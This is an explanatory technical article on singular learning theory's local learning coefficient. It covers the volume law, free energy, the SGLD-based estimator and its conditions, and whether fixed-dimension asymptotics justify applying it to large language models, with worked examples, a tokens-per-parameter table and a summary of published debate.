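# Do fixed-dimension asymptotics justify measuring local learning coefficients in large language models?

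## What is a local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated?

The local learning coefficient describes how far, and in how many directions, a trained neural network's parameters can move before the network gets noticeably worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe of the Tokyo Institute of Technology developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Since 2023 researchers have estimated the coefficient for image classifiers and language models, often to follow how a network changes during training.

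The theorems behind the local learning coefficient describe a limit in which the amount of data grows without bound while the network stays the same size. People disagree about whether these theorems justify measuring the coefficient in large language models, and the disagreement depends on details of what the coefficient is and how it is computed.

### Loss, posterior, degeneracy

A neural network computes a function that depends on a list w of d adjustable numbers, called its parameters. Training changes w to lower a loss, which for a language model is the negative log-probability that the network gave to the piece of text that actually came next. The training loss L_n(w) is the average of this loss over the n examples in the data set, and the population loss L(w) is its average over the distribution that the examples came from. The local learning coefficient is a property of L, but it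 has to be estimated from L_n because nobody can observe that distribution directly.

Bayesian learning produces a distribution over all parameters w, rather than the single w that ordinary training returns. It starts from a prior φ(w), multiplies it by exp(−nL_n(w)), the probability that w assigns to the data, and rescales the result to get the posterior. The posterior weight of a region of parameters depends on both its loss and its size, so a broad valley can outweigh a slightly deeper but narrower one.

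Measuring the size of a valley is awkward when the valley is degenerate, meaning that some movements of w leave the loss unchanged. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a simple example. Suppose one layer of a network multiplies one of its inputs by zero wherever it uses that input. The weights in the previous layer that produce the input then have no effect on the output, so they can take any values. The best parameters then form curves and surfaces, along which the Fisher information (the matrix that measures how fast the model's predictions change in each parameter direction) has zero eigenvalues. Statisticians call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information is positive definite everywhere, and singular otherwise. The textbook large-sample formulas assume a regular model, whose loss near the optimum looks like a bowl.

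### The volume law

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from a local minimum w* of the population loss and a ball around it in which no point has lower loss. Fix a tolerance ε and let V(ε) be the volume of the points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ~ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

for some constant c. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It is always a positive rational number, and m, the multiplicity, is a whole number between 1 and d. When m = 1 there is a handy reading in terms of information: halving an already small tolerance costs λ additional bits to specify the parameters. A small λ means that good parameters stay plentiful as the standard rises.

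With one parameter w and loss w², the points with loss at most ε form an interval of length 2√ε, so the exponent λ is 1/2. With loss w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4) and λ = 1/4. Reducing ε by a factor of 10,000 shrinks the first interval by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of only 10.

With two parameters and the loss (u+v)², every point on the line u = −v is optimal, and the points within tolerance form a strip around that line whose width is proportional to √ε. So λ = 1/2, the same as for a single parameter, because in the coordinates s = u+v and t = u−v the loss is s² and doesn't depend on t. Changing coordinates leaves λ the same because a smooth, invertible change stretches volumes by bounded factors, which can alter c but not the exponent. Lau and colleagues prove this in general, and point out that some measures of flatness based on the Hessian (the matrix of second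 derivatives of the loss) do depend on the choice of coordinates.

The logarithm appears with the loss u²v², which is minimized on the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin. On the square from −1 to 1, the region where u²v² ≤ ε has area exactly 4√ε(1 + ½ log 1/ε), so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. Away from the crossing, say near (½, 0), the loss is approximately v²/4 and m is 1.

The ball used to define λ at a point must be small enough to exclude any more degenerate optimal points, because the most degenerate optimal points in a neighbourhood set the exponent for all of it. For u²v⁴, away from the origin, λ is 1/4 at points on the line v = 0 and 1/2 at points on the line u = 0. If the ball around a point on u = 0 is large enough to include part of v = 0, the volume of near-optimal parameters inside it shrinks with exponent 1/4 instead of 1/2.

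In a regular model, the loss near w* is quadratic with positive curvature in all d directions. The points within tolerance fill an ellipsoid with radii proportional to √ε. Its volume is proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the curvatures affect only c. Every minimum of a regular model therefore has the same λ, which is informative only in singular models, where it can be less than d/2 and can differ between minima.

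For more complicated losses, Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem guarantees coordinates in which the loss becomes a product of even powers, u₁^(2k₁)···u_d^(2k_d), and the change of coordinates multiplies volumes by a factor that behaves like u₁^(h₁)···u_d^(h_d). Then λ is the smallest value of (h_j+1)/(2k_j), and m is the number of j that attain it. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (Watanabe, 2012) works through the loss (ab+c)² + a²b⁴, which comes from a small neural network, and gets λ = 3/4, whereas a regular model with three parameters would have 3/2. Such coordinates are hard to find. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara, 2026) gave the first exact algorithm that covers every polynomial in two variables, and for almost any real network λ still has to be estimated.

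People often call λ a measure of complexity, which is fair if they mean complexity for a given model. Lau and colleagues construct a one-parameter model, w⁸f₁(x) + (1−w⁸)f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The identity function, at w = 1, has λ = 1/2, while the lookup table, at w = 0, has λ = 1/16. The lookup table counts as "simpler" in this model because small changes to w near 0 barely change the output. Lau and colleagues suspect that real networks are less prone to such odd results, though this is a guess.

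### What the coefficient does in Bayesian learning

The volume law is a statement about geometry. It acquires statistical meaning through the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the total posterior weight of a region, before rescaling:

F_n = −log ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw,

with the integral running over the ball around w*. Low free energy means a lot of weight. Watanabe's free energy formula gives its behaviour as n grows:

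F_n = nL_n(w*) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_P(1).

The leading term measures fit. It is the total loss of w* on the data and grows in proportion to n.

A rough argument shows that the two logarithmic terms come from volume. With n examples, the factor exp(−nL_n(w)) is similar for parameter settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n, and it suppresses settings whose loss is higher by much more than that. So the integral is roughly exp(−nL_n(w*)) times V(1/n). Substituting ε = 1/n into the volume law gives V(1/n) = c · n^(−λ) · (log n)^(m−1), and the negative logarithm of this is λ log n − (m−1) log log n, plus a constant. Most of the rigorous proof deals with the random difference between L_n and L.

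The last term, O_P(1), is a random remainder that stays bounded in probability as n goes to infinity. It includes the contributions of the constant c, the curvatures and the prior.

The Bayesian information criterion, which Gideon Schwarz proposed in 1978 for choosing between models, scores a model by its lowest total loss plus (d/2) log n, where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. At a million examples, log n is about 13.8, so each parameter adds 6.9 to the score. For the loss (u+v)², the criterion counts two parameters and adds 13.8, although the data can determine only the sum u+v. Singular learning theory replaces d/2 with λ, which is 1/2 for this loss, and so adds only 6.9. In a regular model, λ equals d/2 and the two penalties agree.

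The formula also implies that the region the posterior favors can change with the number of examples. Suppose region A has a loss 0.001 lower than region B's, but a λ higher by 10. At 10,000 examples, A has an advantage of 10 from its lower loss and a disadvantage of 92 from its larger λ, so the posterior favors B. At a million examples, the advantage is 1,000 and the disadvantage is 138, so the posterior favors A. The switch happens near 117,000 examples. The theory calls such a switch a phase transition, and these transitions are a large part of why researchers look for jumps in the estimated coefficient during training.

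Prediction error also depends on λ. A Bayesian learner predicts by averaging over the whole posterior. Levine explains that if the model can represent the true distribution exactly, the expected error of this prediction is λ/n plus smaller terms. Error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-probability lost by using the prediction in place of the true distribution. In a regular model, the leading term is d/(2n). At 100,000 examples, a model with 1,000 parameters and λ = 100 would therefore have an expected error of about 0.001, compared with 0.005 for a regular model of the same size. The λ in this formula is the global one, the smallest local coefficient among all the optimal parameters. The result covers only Bayesian averaging, and Levine lists as a central open question whether a similar result holds for gradient descent, which produces a single w.

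### From free energy to an estimator

Rearranging the free energy formula gives (F_n − nL_n(w*))/log n as an estimate of λ. Lau and colleagues call this the idealized estimator because F_n cannot practically be computed, since it is an integral over as many dimensions as the network has parameters.

Watanabe found a way round the integral. Insert a factor β, the inverse temperature, and consider

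F_n(β) = −log ∫ exp(−nβL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

At β = 0 this is zero, since the prior integrates to one, and at β = 1 it is the free energy. Its derivative with respect to β is the average of nL_n(w) over the "tempered" posterior, the one proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w))φ(w). So the free energy is the integral of these averages from β = 0 to β = 1, and by the mean value theorem there is some β in between at which a single average equals the whole free energy. The right β depends on the unknown true distribution, but Watanabe proved that β log n tends to 1. Averaging nL_n(w) at β = 1/log n is therefore a usable stand-in for F_n. Substituting it into the idealized estimator gives

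λ̂ = nβ ( E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*) ), with β = 1/log n,

where E is the average over the tempered posterior near w*.

A shorter derivation of the same formula shows more clearly what it measures. Let t be the amount by which the loss at a sampled w exceeds the loss at w*. By the volume law, with m = 1 for simplicity, the volume of parameters at excess t is proportional to t^(λ−1), and the tempered posterior weights them by e^(−nβt). So t follows a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ), and multiplying the mean excess loss by nβ gives λ. The result is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Physicists measure heat capacity in a similar way, by warming a system slightly and recording how much its energy rises.

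The samples typically sit about λ/(nβ) above the minimum loss, so the estimate reflects the shape of the loss at about that height and misses finer features. With a million examples and β = 1/log n, nβ is about 72,000. Watanabe's theorem allows β = β₀/log n for any positive constant β₀, so estimates at different temperatures should agree once n is large enough. A range of temperatures over which they agree is called a plateau. Chen and Murfet (2025) note in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* that practitioners often use values other than 1/log n because the sampling procedure behaves better there.

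The theorem also gives an error term: at β = 1/log n, the estimate fluctuates around λ by U√(λ/(2 log n)), where U is random with mean zero and, if the model can represent the true distribution, variance below one. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles log n, which shrinks this fluctuation by a factor of only 1.4. The fluctuation is small relative to λ when λ is large. For λ = 50 and a million examples, it is less than 3 percent of λ.

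### Keeping the samples near w*

The derivation assumes an average over a ball around w*. Confining a sampler to a ball is difficult in practice, and a sampler with nothing to confine it may drift off to some other part of the parameter space. Lau and colleagues replace the ball's hard edge with a steady pull towards w*, and sample from

p(w) ∝ exp( −nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖² ).

The constant γ is the localization strength. A direction x in which the loss rises as hx²/2 contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate. This contribution is close to the correct value of 1/2 when nβh is much larger than γ, but close to zero when nβh is much smaller. In that case the estimator counts a curved direction as flat. If the network is fixed and n grows, nβh eventually becomes much larger than γ for every direction with any curvature.

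Lau and colleagues show that the version with the soft pull has a free energy expansion of the same form, with its own coefficient. They conjecture, but do not prove, that this coefficient equals λ for suitable γ, and their experiments support the conjecture.

### The sampling procedure

To draw samples from this distribution, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is close to ordinary training with noise added. Write η for the step size. Each update is

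w ← w + (η/2) [ γ(w* − w) − nβ∇L_B(w) ] + noise,

where L_B is the average loss on a small random batch of examples. In order, the procedure runs as follows.

1. Start at w = w*.
2. Draw a batch, compute its loss at the current w, and store that loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the batch loss and multiply it by −nβ. This pushes w downhill.
4. Add the pull γ(w* − w).
5. Move w by η/2 times the sum, then add independent Gaussian noise of variance η to every parameter.
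6. Repeat from step 2, usually thousands of times.
7. Discard the losses from the early steps, average the rest, subtract L_n(w*), and multiply by nβ. The result is λ̂.

The noise pushes the sample toward higher loss and the gradient pulls it back, so the loss eventually settles at a roughly constant level above its starting value. The estimator uses that level. Each update takes about as much computation as a training step, which makes the method feasible for large networks. Lau and colleagues tested it on deep linear networks (networks that only multiply matrices), running between 10,000 and 50,000 steps and keeping the last tenth.

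The step size needs the most care. If it is too small, the loss is still rising when the run ends, and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors inflate the estimate or the run overflows. Sometimes the sampler moves into a region with lower loss than w*, which can make λ̂ negative even though λ never is. A larger γ prevents this, but too large a γ overwhelms the gradient, so they advise keeping γ between 1 and 10.

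Nobody has proved that SGLD samples correctly in networks like these. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, reviewed the existing convergence proofs and found that they assume the gradient of the loss grows at most linearly with distance, or a comparable condition. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so this assumption fails for two or more layers. Confidence in the sampler is based on tests in networks whose true coefficient is known.

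### The formal conditions

The guarantee is that λ̂ is asymptotically unbiased, meaning that its average over possible data sets tends to λ(w*) as n goes to infinity. It requires the following conditions, drawn from Watanabe, from Lau and colleagues, and from Hitchcock and Hoogland.

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and every parameter setting allows the same outcomes as that distribution does.
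- The parameters range over a closed, bounded neighbourhood of w* with an analytic boundary, and the prior is smooth and positive at w*.
- The log-probabilities are analytic in w, meaning that near every point they equal their own power series, and they have finite moments.
- All the best parameters in the neighbourhood give the same distribution, and the mean square of the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameters and any other is at most a constant times its mean. This is the condition of relatively finite variance. It holds automatically when the model can represent the truth exactly. For real data, Lau and colleagues say, it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is.
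- The point w* is a local minimum of the population loss L, and it is at least as degenerate as any other minimum in the neighbourhood.
- The inverse temperature is β₀/log n, and the average runs over the exact tempered posterior on that neighbourhood.

The condition that w* be a minimum of L may not hold in practice, because training uses only L_n and researchers take whatever parameters it reached as w*. This choice uses the same data to find w* and to measure around it, though Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in deep linear networks. A more serious problem arises if w* is not a minimum of L. At a saddle, the loss decreases in some directions, so the volume of nearby parameters with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to zero with ε. The usual definition of λ then no longer applies, as Levine notes, but the sampling procedure still returns a number.

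## Which limit do the theorems take, and how far from it are language models?

Watanabe's theorems use the fixed-dimension limit, in which the number of parameters d stays constant while the number of examples n goes to infinity. Language model developers, however, usually build a larger network when they collect more text. Another branch of theory uses the proportional limit, in which n and d go to infinity together while their ratio stays constant.

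A trained network has a single n and a single d, so strictly it is in neither limit. Each limit gives an approximation, and people disagree about whether the fixed-dimension one is accurate for a network with billions of parameters.

### What changes when the network grows with the data

Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and it is simple enough to solve exactly in the proportional limit. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression*, derive its prediction error. Suppose each input has d independent coordinates of variance one, the true weight vector has length one, and the labels contain noise of variance σ². Write q for d/n and r for the strength of the penalty. Then

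κ = ½ [ r + q − 1 + √((r + q − 1)² + 4r) ],  γ = q/(1 + κ)²,

error = [ κ²/(1 + κ)² + σ²γ ] / (1 − γ).

The error is the mean squared distance between the predicted and the noise-free output. κ is an effective penalty, larger than r because the sample of inputs is finite. The error depends on n and d only through q, so a thousand parameters with 2,000 examples give the same error as a million parameters with 2 million examples. In the fixed-dimension limit, q goes to zero, and so does the error if the penalty is negligible.

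With a negligible penalty and more examples than parameters, the formula reduces to σ²q/(1 − q), whereas the fixed-dimension theory predicts σ²q. The first value is about 5 percent larger at 20 examples per parameter, twice as large at two, and 11 times as large at 1.1. With fewer examples than parameters, the data leave part of the true weight vector undetermined, which adds a term 1 − n/d to the error. The fixed-dimension formula has no such term. Atanasov and colleagues found excellent agreement between their formulas and simulations.

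So for prediction error in this regular model, 20 examples per parameter is already close to the fixed-dimension limit. The free energy behaves differently. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1/d on each weight, the length of the weight vector stays near one as d grows. The data then narrow each weight's variance from 1/d to about σ²/n, which adds ½ log(n/(dσ²)) per weight to the free energy. This contribution grows as ½ log n in the fixed-dimension limit but is constant in the proportional limit. In the proportional limit, the free energy is therefore n times some function of n/d, with no separate log n term for λ to multiply.

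Solved cases in the proportional limit go only a little beyond linear models. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) reviews results for perceptrons, autoencoders and simple attention layers, all in the limit where the dimension of the data grows with the number of samples while the number of hidden units stays finite. A large transformer is wide and deep, so the proportional limit isn't a ready-made replacement for Watanabe's theory.

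### Two idealizations

As n goes to infinity with d fixed, the training loss L_n approaches the population loss L, and λ log n outgrows every other term in the free energy except the fit. Either idealization can fail without the other.

The posterior depends on the training loss L_n, whereas λ is a property of the population loss L. In linear regression with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, L_n is flat in at least 900 directions, whatever the true distribution is. The volume exponent computed from L_n is at most 50, while the exponent computed from L is 500. The two losses can also differ widely in neural networks. Levine cites a result that a two-layer network with 2n + k parameters can fit any labels on n points with k coordinates, so the training loss can reach zero on labels that are pure noise. Having more examples than parameters rules out the flat directions in the regression example,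 but it does not show that L_n follows L closely enough near w* for their exponents to agree.

Even if L were known exactly, the posterior for n examples would barely distinguish losses that differ by less than 1/n. The exponent describes what happens as that tolerance goes to zero. Whether 1/n is small enough for the exponent to apply depends on the shape of L, so removing the sampling noise doesn't help.

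### How large is the "bounded" remainder?

The free energy formula ends in a remainder that is bounded in probability. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) states the theorem in a slightly stronger form, in which the remainder converges to a random variable as n grows. In both versions the bound is for one fixed model, so it can differ between models and may grow with d.

In a regular model it does grow with d, and one can write it out. Let I be the Fisher information at w*. Approximating the loss by a quadratic gives

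F_n = nL_n(w*) + (d/2) log n + ½ log det I − (d/2) log 2π − log φ(w*) − ½χ²_d,

plus terms that vanish as n grows. Here χ²_d is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, so its mean is d. The determinant of I is the product of its d eigenvalues, so ½ log det I equals d/2 times the average log-eigenvalue. All the terms after (d/2) log n belong to the "bounded" remainder, and typically each of them is proportional to d.

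Consider a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, where each token counts as an example. For illustration, we assume that the eigenvalues of I have a geometric mean of one millionth and that the prior on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.02, about the spread of the weights themselves.

| Term | Value, in billions |
|---|---|
| (d/2) log n | +979 |
| ½ log det I | −484 |
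| −(d/2) log 2π | −64 |
| −log φ(w*) | −175 |
| −½χ²_d, on average | −35 |
| Sum | +221 |

The remainder cancels more than three quarters of the leading complexity term. Dividing the sum by log n, as the idealized estimator of Lau and colleagues does, would give 7.9 billion, whereas λ is 35 billion. With a geometric mean near 2 × 10⁻⁹, the sum would be zero. (Well before that, many directions would be so flat that the prior, rather than the data, determines the posterior there, and the quadratic formula would stop applying.)

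Only part of this problem affects the estimator used in practice. Constant factors in the volume law drop out of the average excess loss, so if the loss is exactly quadratic and the pull towards w* is weak enough, the estimator returns d/2 whatever the eigenvalues are. The large remainder mostly weakens the interpretation of λ, especially the claim that the posterior puts more mass on regions with small λ.

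Suppose two regions have equal loss and their coefficients differ by 10. At 1.4 trillion examples, this makes the free energy of the region with the smaller λ lower by 280. Suppose also that each region has about a billion curved directions, and that the curvatures in the region with the smaller λ are higher by one part in a million on average. This raises its free energy by 500, so the posterior puts more probability on the other region. Lau and colleagues describe the curvature constant as less significant than the exponent. That is true for a fixed network once n is large enough, but here n would have to exceed e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, before the difference in λ outweighed the difference in curvature.

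For regular models, mathematicians know roughly how the error of the quadratic approximation depends on d. *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions* (Katsevich, 2023) proves that n must in general be much larger than d² before a Gaussian accurately approximates the whole posterior. With 70 billion parameters, d² is 3.5 billion times larger than an n of 1.4 trillion. The free energy needs only the logarithm of the integral, which can be approximated accurately with a smaller n. *High-dimensional Laplace asymptotics up to the concentration threshold* (Katsevich and Katsevich, 2026) expands this logarithm in corrections of order at most d²/n, d³/n² and so on, and controls the error as long as d/n tends to zero quickly enough for the chosen number of terms.

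At 20 examples per parameter, each correction in that series is about a twentieth of the one before. The first is of order 3.5 billion, only 0.4 percent of (d/2) log n. If the hidden constants are moderate, the determinant and the prior matter far more than the departure from a quadratic. But Katsevich and Katsevich assume a single nondegenerate minimum, which a singular network lacks by definition, and derivatives that stay bounded as d grows. They also place the proportional limit outside the regime where the posterior concentrates around its minimum, so their theorem does not cover a constant ratio of 20.

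### Tokens per parameter

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) recommends increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion as the computing budget grows. DeepMind's own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter. A series of models built on this advice would keep the ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant, as in the proportional limit.

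Many developers have since trained smaller networks for much longer, because they are cheaper to run. Many have also adopted mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a fraction of the network, so the active parameters are far fewer than the total. The table uses the developers' published figures for Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI), Qwen3 (Alibaba's Qwen team), GLM-5 (Z.ai) and SmolLM3 (Hugging Face). It also includes two sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, with many checkpoints, for research on training.

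| Model | Parameters (active) | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 2023 | 6.9 billion | 0.3 trillion | 44 | 44 |
| Pythia-1B, 2023 | 1.0 billion | 0.3 trillion | 300 | 300 |
| Kimi K2, 2025 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 |
| Qwen3-235B, 2025 | 235 billion (22 billion) | 36 trillion | 150 | 1,600 |
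| GLM-5, 2026 | 744 billion (40 billion) | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |
| SmolLM3, 2025 | 3 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, 2025 | 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 60,000 | 60,000 |

In the theorems, d is the total number of parameters, because the posterior covers every parameter, whether or not a given token uses it. Counting tokens per active parameter makes mixture-of-experts models look closer to the fixed-dimension limit than they are. Kimi K2 sends each token to 8 of 384 specialized experts per layer. If the load is even, each expert processes about 2 percent of the tokens, or 320 billion.

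The ratio is unknown for the strongest commercial models. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size and the details of its training data, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish these numbers for their leading models. The ratio can also be unknown for models with openly released weights. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025, it gave the parameter counts but described the training data only as trillions of tokens.

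The theorems also require independent samples, but tokens in the same passage depend heavily on one another. Pythia's 300 billion training tokens came in about 146 million contexts of 2,048 tokens. Counting each context as one example gives 0.14 examples per parameter for Pythia-1B and 0.02 for Pythia-6.9B. This probably understates the amount of data, since a long passage carries more information than a single draw, but counting every token overstates it. The choice also changes log n, which is 26.4 for tokens and 18.8 for contexts.

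Experimenters choose nβ separately from the length of the training run, so none of these ratios determines the nβ at which they measure λ.

### The objection and the replies

Joar Skalse, who had earlier worked on why neural networks generalize, gave the best-known version of the objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He was disputing the claim that singular learning theory explains generalization, and was not writing about the estimator. He thinks the puzzle is why networks generalize when data are scarce relative to what they can express. His example is a network with 500,000 parameters that learns from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and still does well on new ones. Classical learning theory already guarantees that any sufficiently well-behaved learner generalizes given unlimited data, so he found another theorem about unlimited data fairly uninteresting.

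Skalse added that the infinite-data assumption is more doubtful when combined with the assumption that the loss is analytic. Networks built from ReLU units, which output either zero or their input, have losses that contain kinks and so are not analytic. An analytic function can approximate such a loss as closely as one likes, but it may be flatter than the original where two valleys cross. The prediction that the posterior concentrates at that crossing may then come from the approximation rather than from the original loss.

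His main objection, which would apply even if the limit were harmless, is that a function with a small λ need not be simple in any ordinary sense, as with the lookup table with λ = 1/16. He offered a 15-parameter model of quartic polynomials in which, he argued, x⁴ has a smaller λ than simpler functions that fit the same data. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne and a co-author of the paper that introduced the local learning coefficient, replied that he wasn't sure this example worked, but agreed that such models exist. He thinks λ measures how much information it takes to refine an almost correct parameter within a given model, and that nobody should expect it to match a notion of simplicity that doesn't depend on the model.

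Murfet thought that singular learning theory comes close to explaining how a model with too many parameters can generalize at all, but that it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. Skalse agreed that this was a fair statement of his own position. He also thought the theory might help with sudden changes during training, and he didn't share the common worry that gradient descent is not Bayesian.

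Murfet conceded that the limit's relevance in practice was one of the main open questions about the theory, and wrote that "the validity of asymptotics is an empirical question". He said the free energy formula had worked surprisingly well in toy models at fairly small n, but it was still unclear whether it stays useful for larger models with the amounts of data that language models use. Skalse largely agreed that experiments should settle the question. Another commenter was more confident, and expected realistic networks to have enough data for approximate singularities to show up in measurements.

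Dmitry Vaintrob, who has published experiments with the estimator, criticizes the measurements more directly. In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* he accepts that for any fixed network the theory is right once n is large enough. But he objects that it treats the number of parameters as a constant while n grows, so the errors at finite n can be very large. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee the prediction is exponential in some power of the number of parameters. For this reason he calls an appeal to the theorem "true but boring".

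Vaintrob also points out that the theorem depends on exact degeneracy. Suppose a network implements a neat algorithm only approximately, because it uses a sum of sigmoid functions in place of a polynomial. The idealized loss may be highly singular, but the tiny error gives the true loss some curvature in directions where the idealized loss is flat. As n goes to infinity, this curvature affects the posterior. The theorem then describes a model that is nearly regular, apart from symmetries built into the architecture, and does not capture the degeneracy that looked interesting in the idealized loss.

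He doesn't think the worst case is decisive, since many systems with exponential worst-case bounds settle down much sooner. But he argues from two worked examples that some realistic cases do fail. He still values the experiments, but would prefer to call the estimate a heat capacity, which is well defined without reference to singularities.

### Why n/d alone does not decide the matter

Watanabe's theorem contains no threshold in n/d, the ratio of tokens to parameters, so no value of the ratio is either sufficient or too small. The objection therefore can't simply be that twenty tokens per parameter is not infinity.

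Consider a model with a single parameter and the loss w⁴ + 0.001w². The quartic term dominates until the loss falls to about one millionth, and the quadratic term dominates below that. The true λ is 1/2, because only the quadratic term matters in the limit. Sampling with the loss multiplied by 10,000 and applying the estimator's formula gives 0.27, close to the 1/4 of a pure quartic. Multiplying by 100 million gives 0.49. So even ten thousand examples per parameter are too few to recover the true coefficient here. The example also illustrates Vaintrob's point about approximate singularities. Although 0.27 is not the true λ, it arguably describes the model better at ordinary amounts of data.

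The ratio can mislead in the other direction as well. If we add a billion weights to any network, but the next layer multiplies their only output by a fixed zero, the loss, λ and the predictions stay the same, yet n/d may fall by a factor of a thousand. Real networks are less clear-cut, but they also have many directions in parameter space that hardly affect the loss, and these count fully towards d.

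Theories of high-dimensional regression deal with this by replacing d with an effective dimension. When the input coordinates have different variances η_i, the γ in the ridge formula of Atanasov and colleagues becomes (1/n) Σ η_i²/(η_i + κ)². Each coordinate adds nearly 1 to the sum if its variance is well above κ and nearly 0 if it is well below. A regression with a million coordinates, of which 100 have substantial variance and the rest almost none, can therefore behave like a problem with 100 parameters. *Mixed Laplace approximation for marginal posterior and Bayesian inference in error-in-operator model* (2023) reports a similar result by Vladimir Spokoiny for Gaussian approximations to the posterior. The result requires n to be much larger than the cube of an effective dimension.

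For λ, 1/n should be compared with the losses at which directions change from looking flat to looking curved. If some directions are clearly curved and the others look flat down to losses far below 1/n, the exponent can settle at a modest ratio of examples to parameters. If the curvatures are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, each increase in n makes a few more directions look curved, and the apparent exponent keeps rising even at 60,000 tokens per parameter.

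## In networks whose coefficient is known, how much data does it take to see it?

Mathematicians have worked out λ exactly for a few kinds of network, so the estimator can be checked against it. In deep linear networks, its estimates come close with as few as one training example per hundred parameters. In a small nonlinear network that learns to output zero, thousands of examples per parameter are probably too few.

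### Deep linear networks

A deep linear network computes a function that a single matrix could compute, but its loss is a complicated polynomial in the weights, with many degenerate minima. Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the coefficient of these networks in 2024. Zach Furman and Edmund Lau's *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* uses the formula to test the estimator, and Lau and colleagues report the same tests.

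The networks had random depths and widths, with weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. About half of the weight matrices were then reduced to a random lower rank. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output.) Each network's own outputs, with no noise added, served as its training labels, so its initial weights already fit the data perfectly.

| Parameters d (approximate) | Widths | Examples n | n/d | Networks reported |
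|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 100 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 50–500 | 1 million | 10 | 100 |
| 1 million | 100–1,000 | 1 million | 1 | 99 |
| 10 million | 500–2,000 | 1 million | 0.1 | 93 |
| 100 million | 500–3,000 | 1 million | 0.01 | 54 |

The estimates followed the theoretical values at every size, even when Lau and colleagues trained a network with ordinary gradient descent and measured the coefficient at the resulting parameters.

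Some runs failed because the sampler became unstable and overflowed. Furman and Lau attribute the number of networks to both their computing budget and these failures, but they don't say how much each contributed, so the failure rate at 100 million parameters is unknown. They tuned the step size once per network size, not for each network. Their diagnostic for numerical error was poor in some completed runs, so those estimates may be less reliable.

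The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, the smallest among all the perfect solutions, while the experiments measured the local coefficient at a randomly chosen solution. For two square layers of even width H whose product should be zero, the global coefficient is 3H²/8, but the local coefficient is H²/2, a third larger, at a solution where the first layer is zero and the second is invertible. Lau and colleagues didn't expect the global and local coefficients to differ much in their networks, but couldn't be certain.

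In 2025 Hitchcock and Hoogland used these networks, with 100,000 to 100 million parameters, to benchmark samplers. The most accurate samplers were versions of SGLD that adapt the step size to each parameter, as the optimizers RMSProp and Adam do in training. They also tested samplers on "generic" solutions, but finding the local coefficient of these requires solving a series of integer optimization problems, which is feasible only for smaller networks.

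### Why so few examples were enough

A hundredth of an example per parameter sounds far too little. But the loss of a deep linear network depends on the weights only through their product, which has far fewer entries than the network has weights. If N square matrices of width H have a product of rank r, Aoyagi's formula gives

λ ≈ r(2H − r)/2 + (H − r)²(N + 1)/(4N),

with an error of at most N/16. The first term is half the number of parameters needed to describe a matrix of rank r, and the second comes from keeping the remaining singular values at zero.

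With 25 layers of width 2,000, the network has 100 million parameters, so a regular model of that size would have λ = 50 million. The formula gives λ = 2 million if the product has full rank and 1.2 million if its rank is 200. So most of the reduction comes from depth, and low rank reduces λ by less than a further factor of two.

Even 1.2 million is more than the number of examples, but each example supplies 2,000 output values, or 2 billion in all. Since the labels contain no noise, 2,000 independent examples would determine the product exactly. We calculate that with a million examples and at most 3,000 inputs, the training loss should stay between about 0.89 and 1.11 times the population loss at every setting of the weights. A constant factor can't change a volume exponent, so the two losses have the same λ. The tests therefore barely address the concern that L_n might differ from L. They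 mainly test the sampler and whether the tolerance is small enough.

The tolerance is small enough because the targets' singular values beyond their rank are exactly zero and the rest are typically large. The degenerate part of the loss also has no characteristic scale. When the product should be zero, multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the loss by a power of that constant, as with the loss w⁴, so the valley has the same shape at every loss level.

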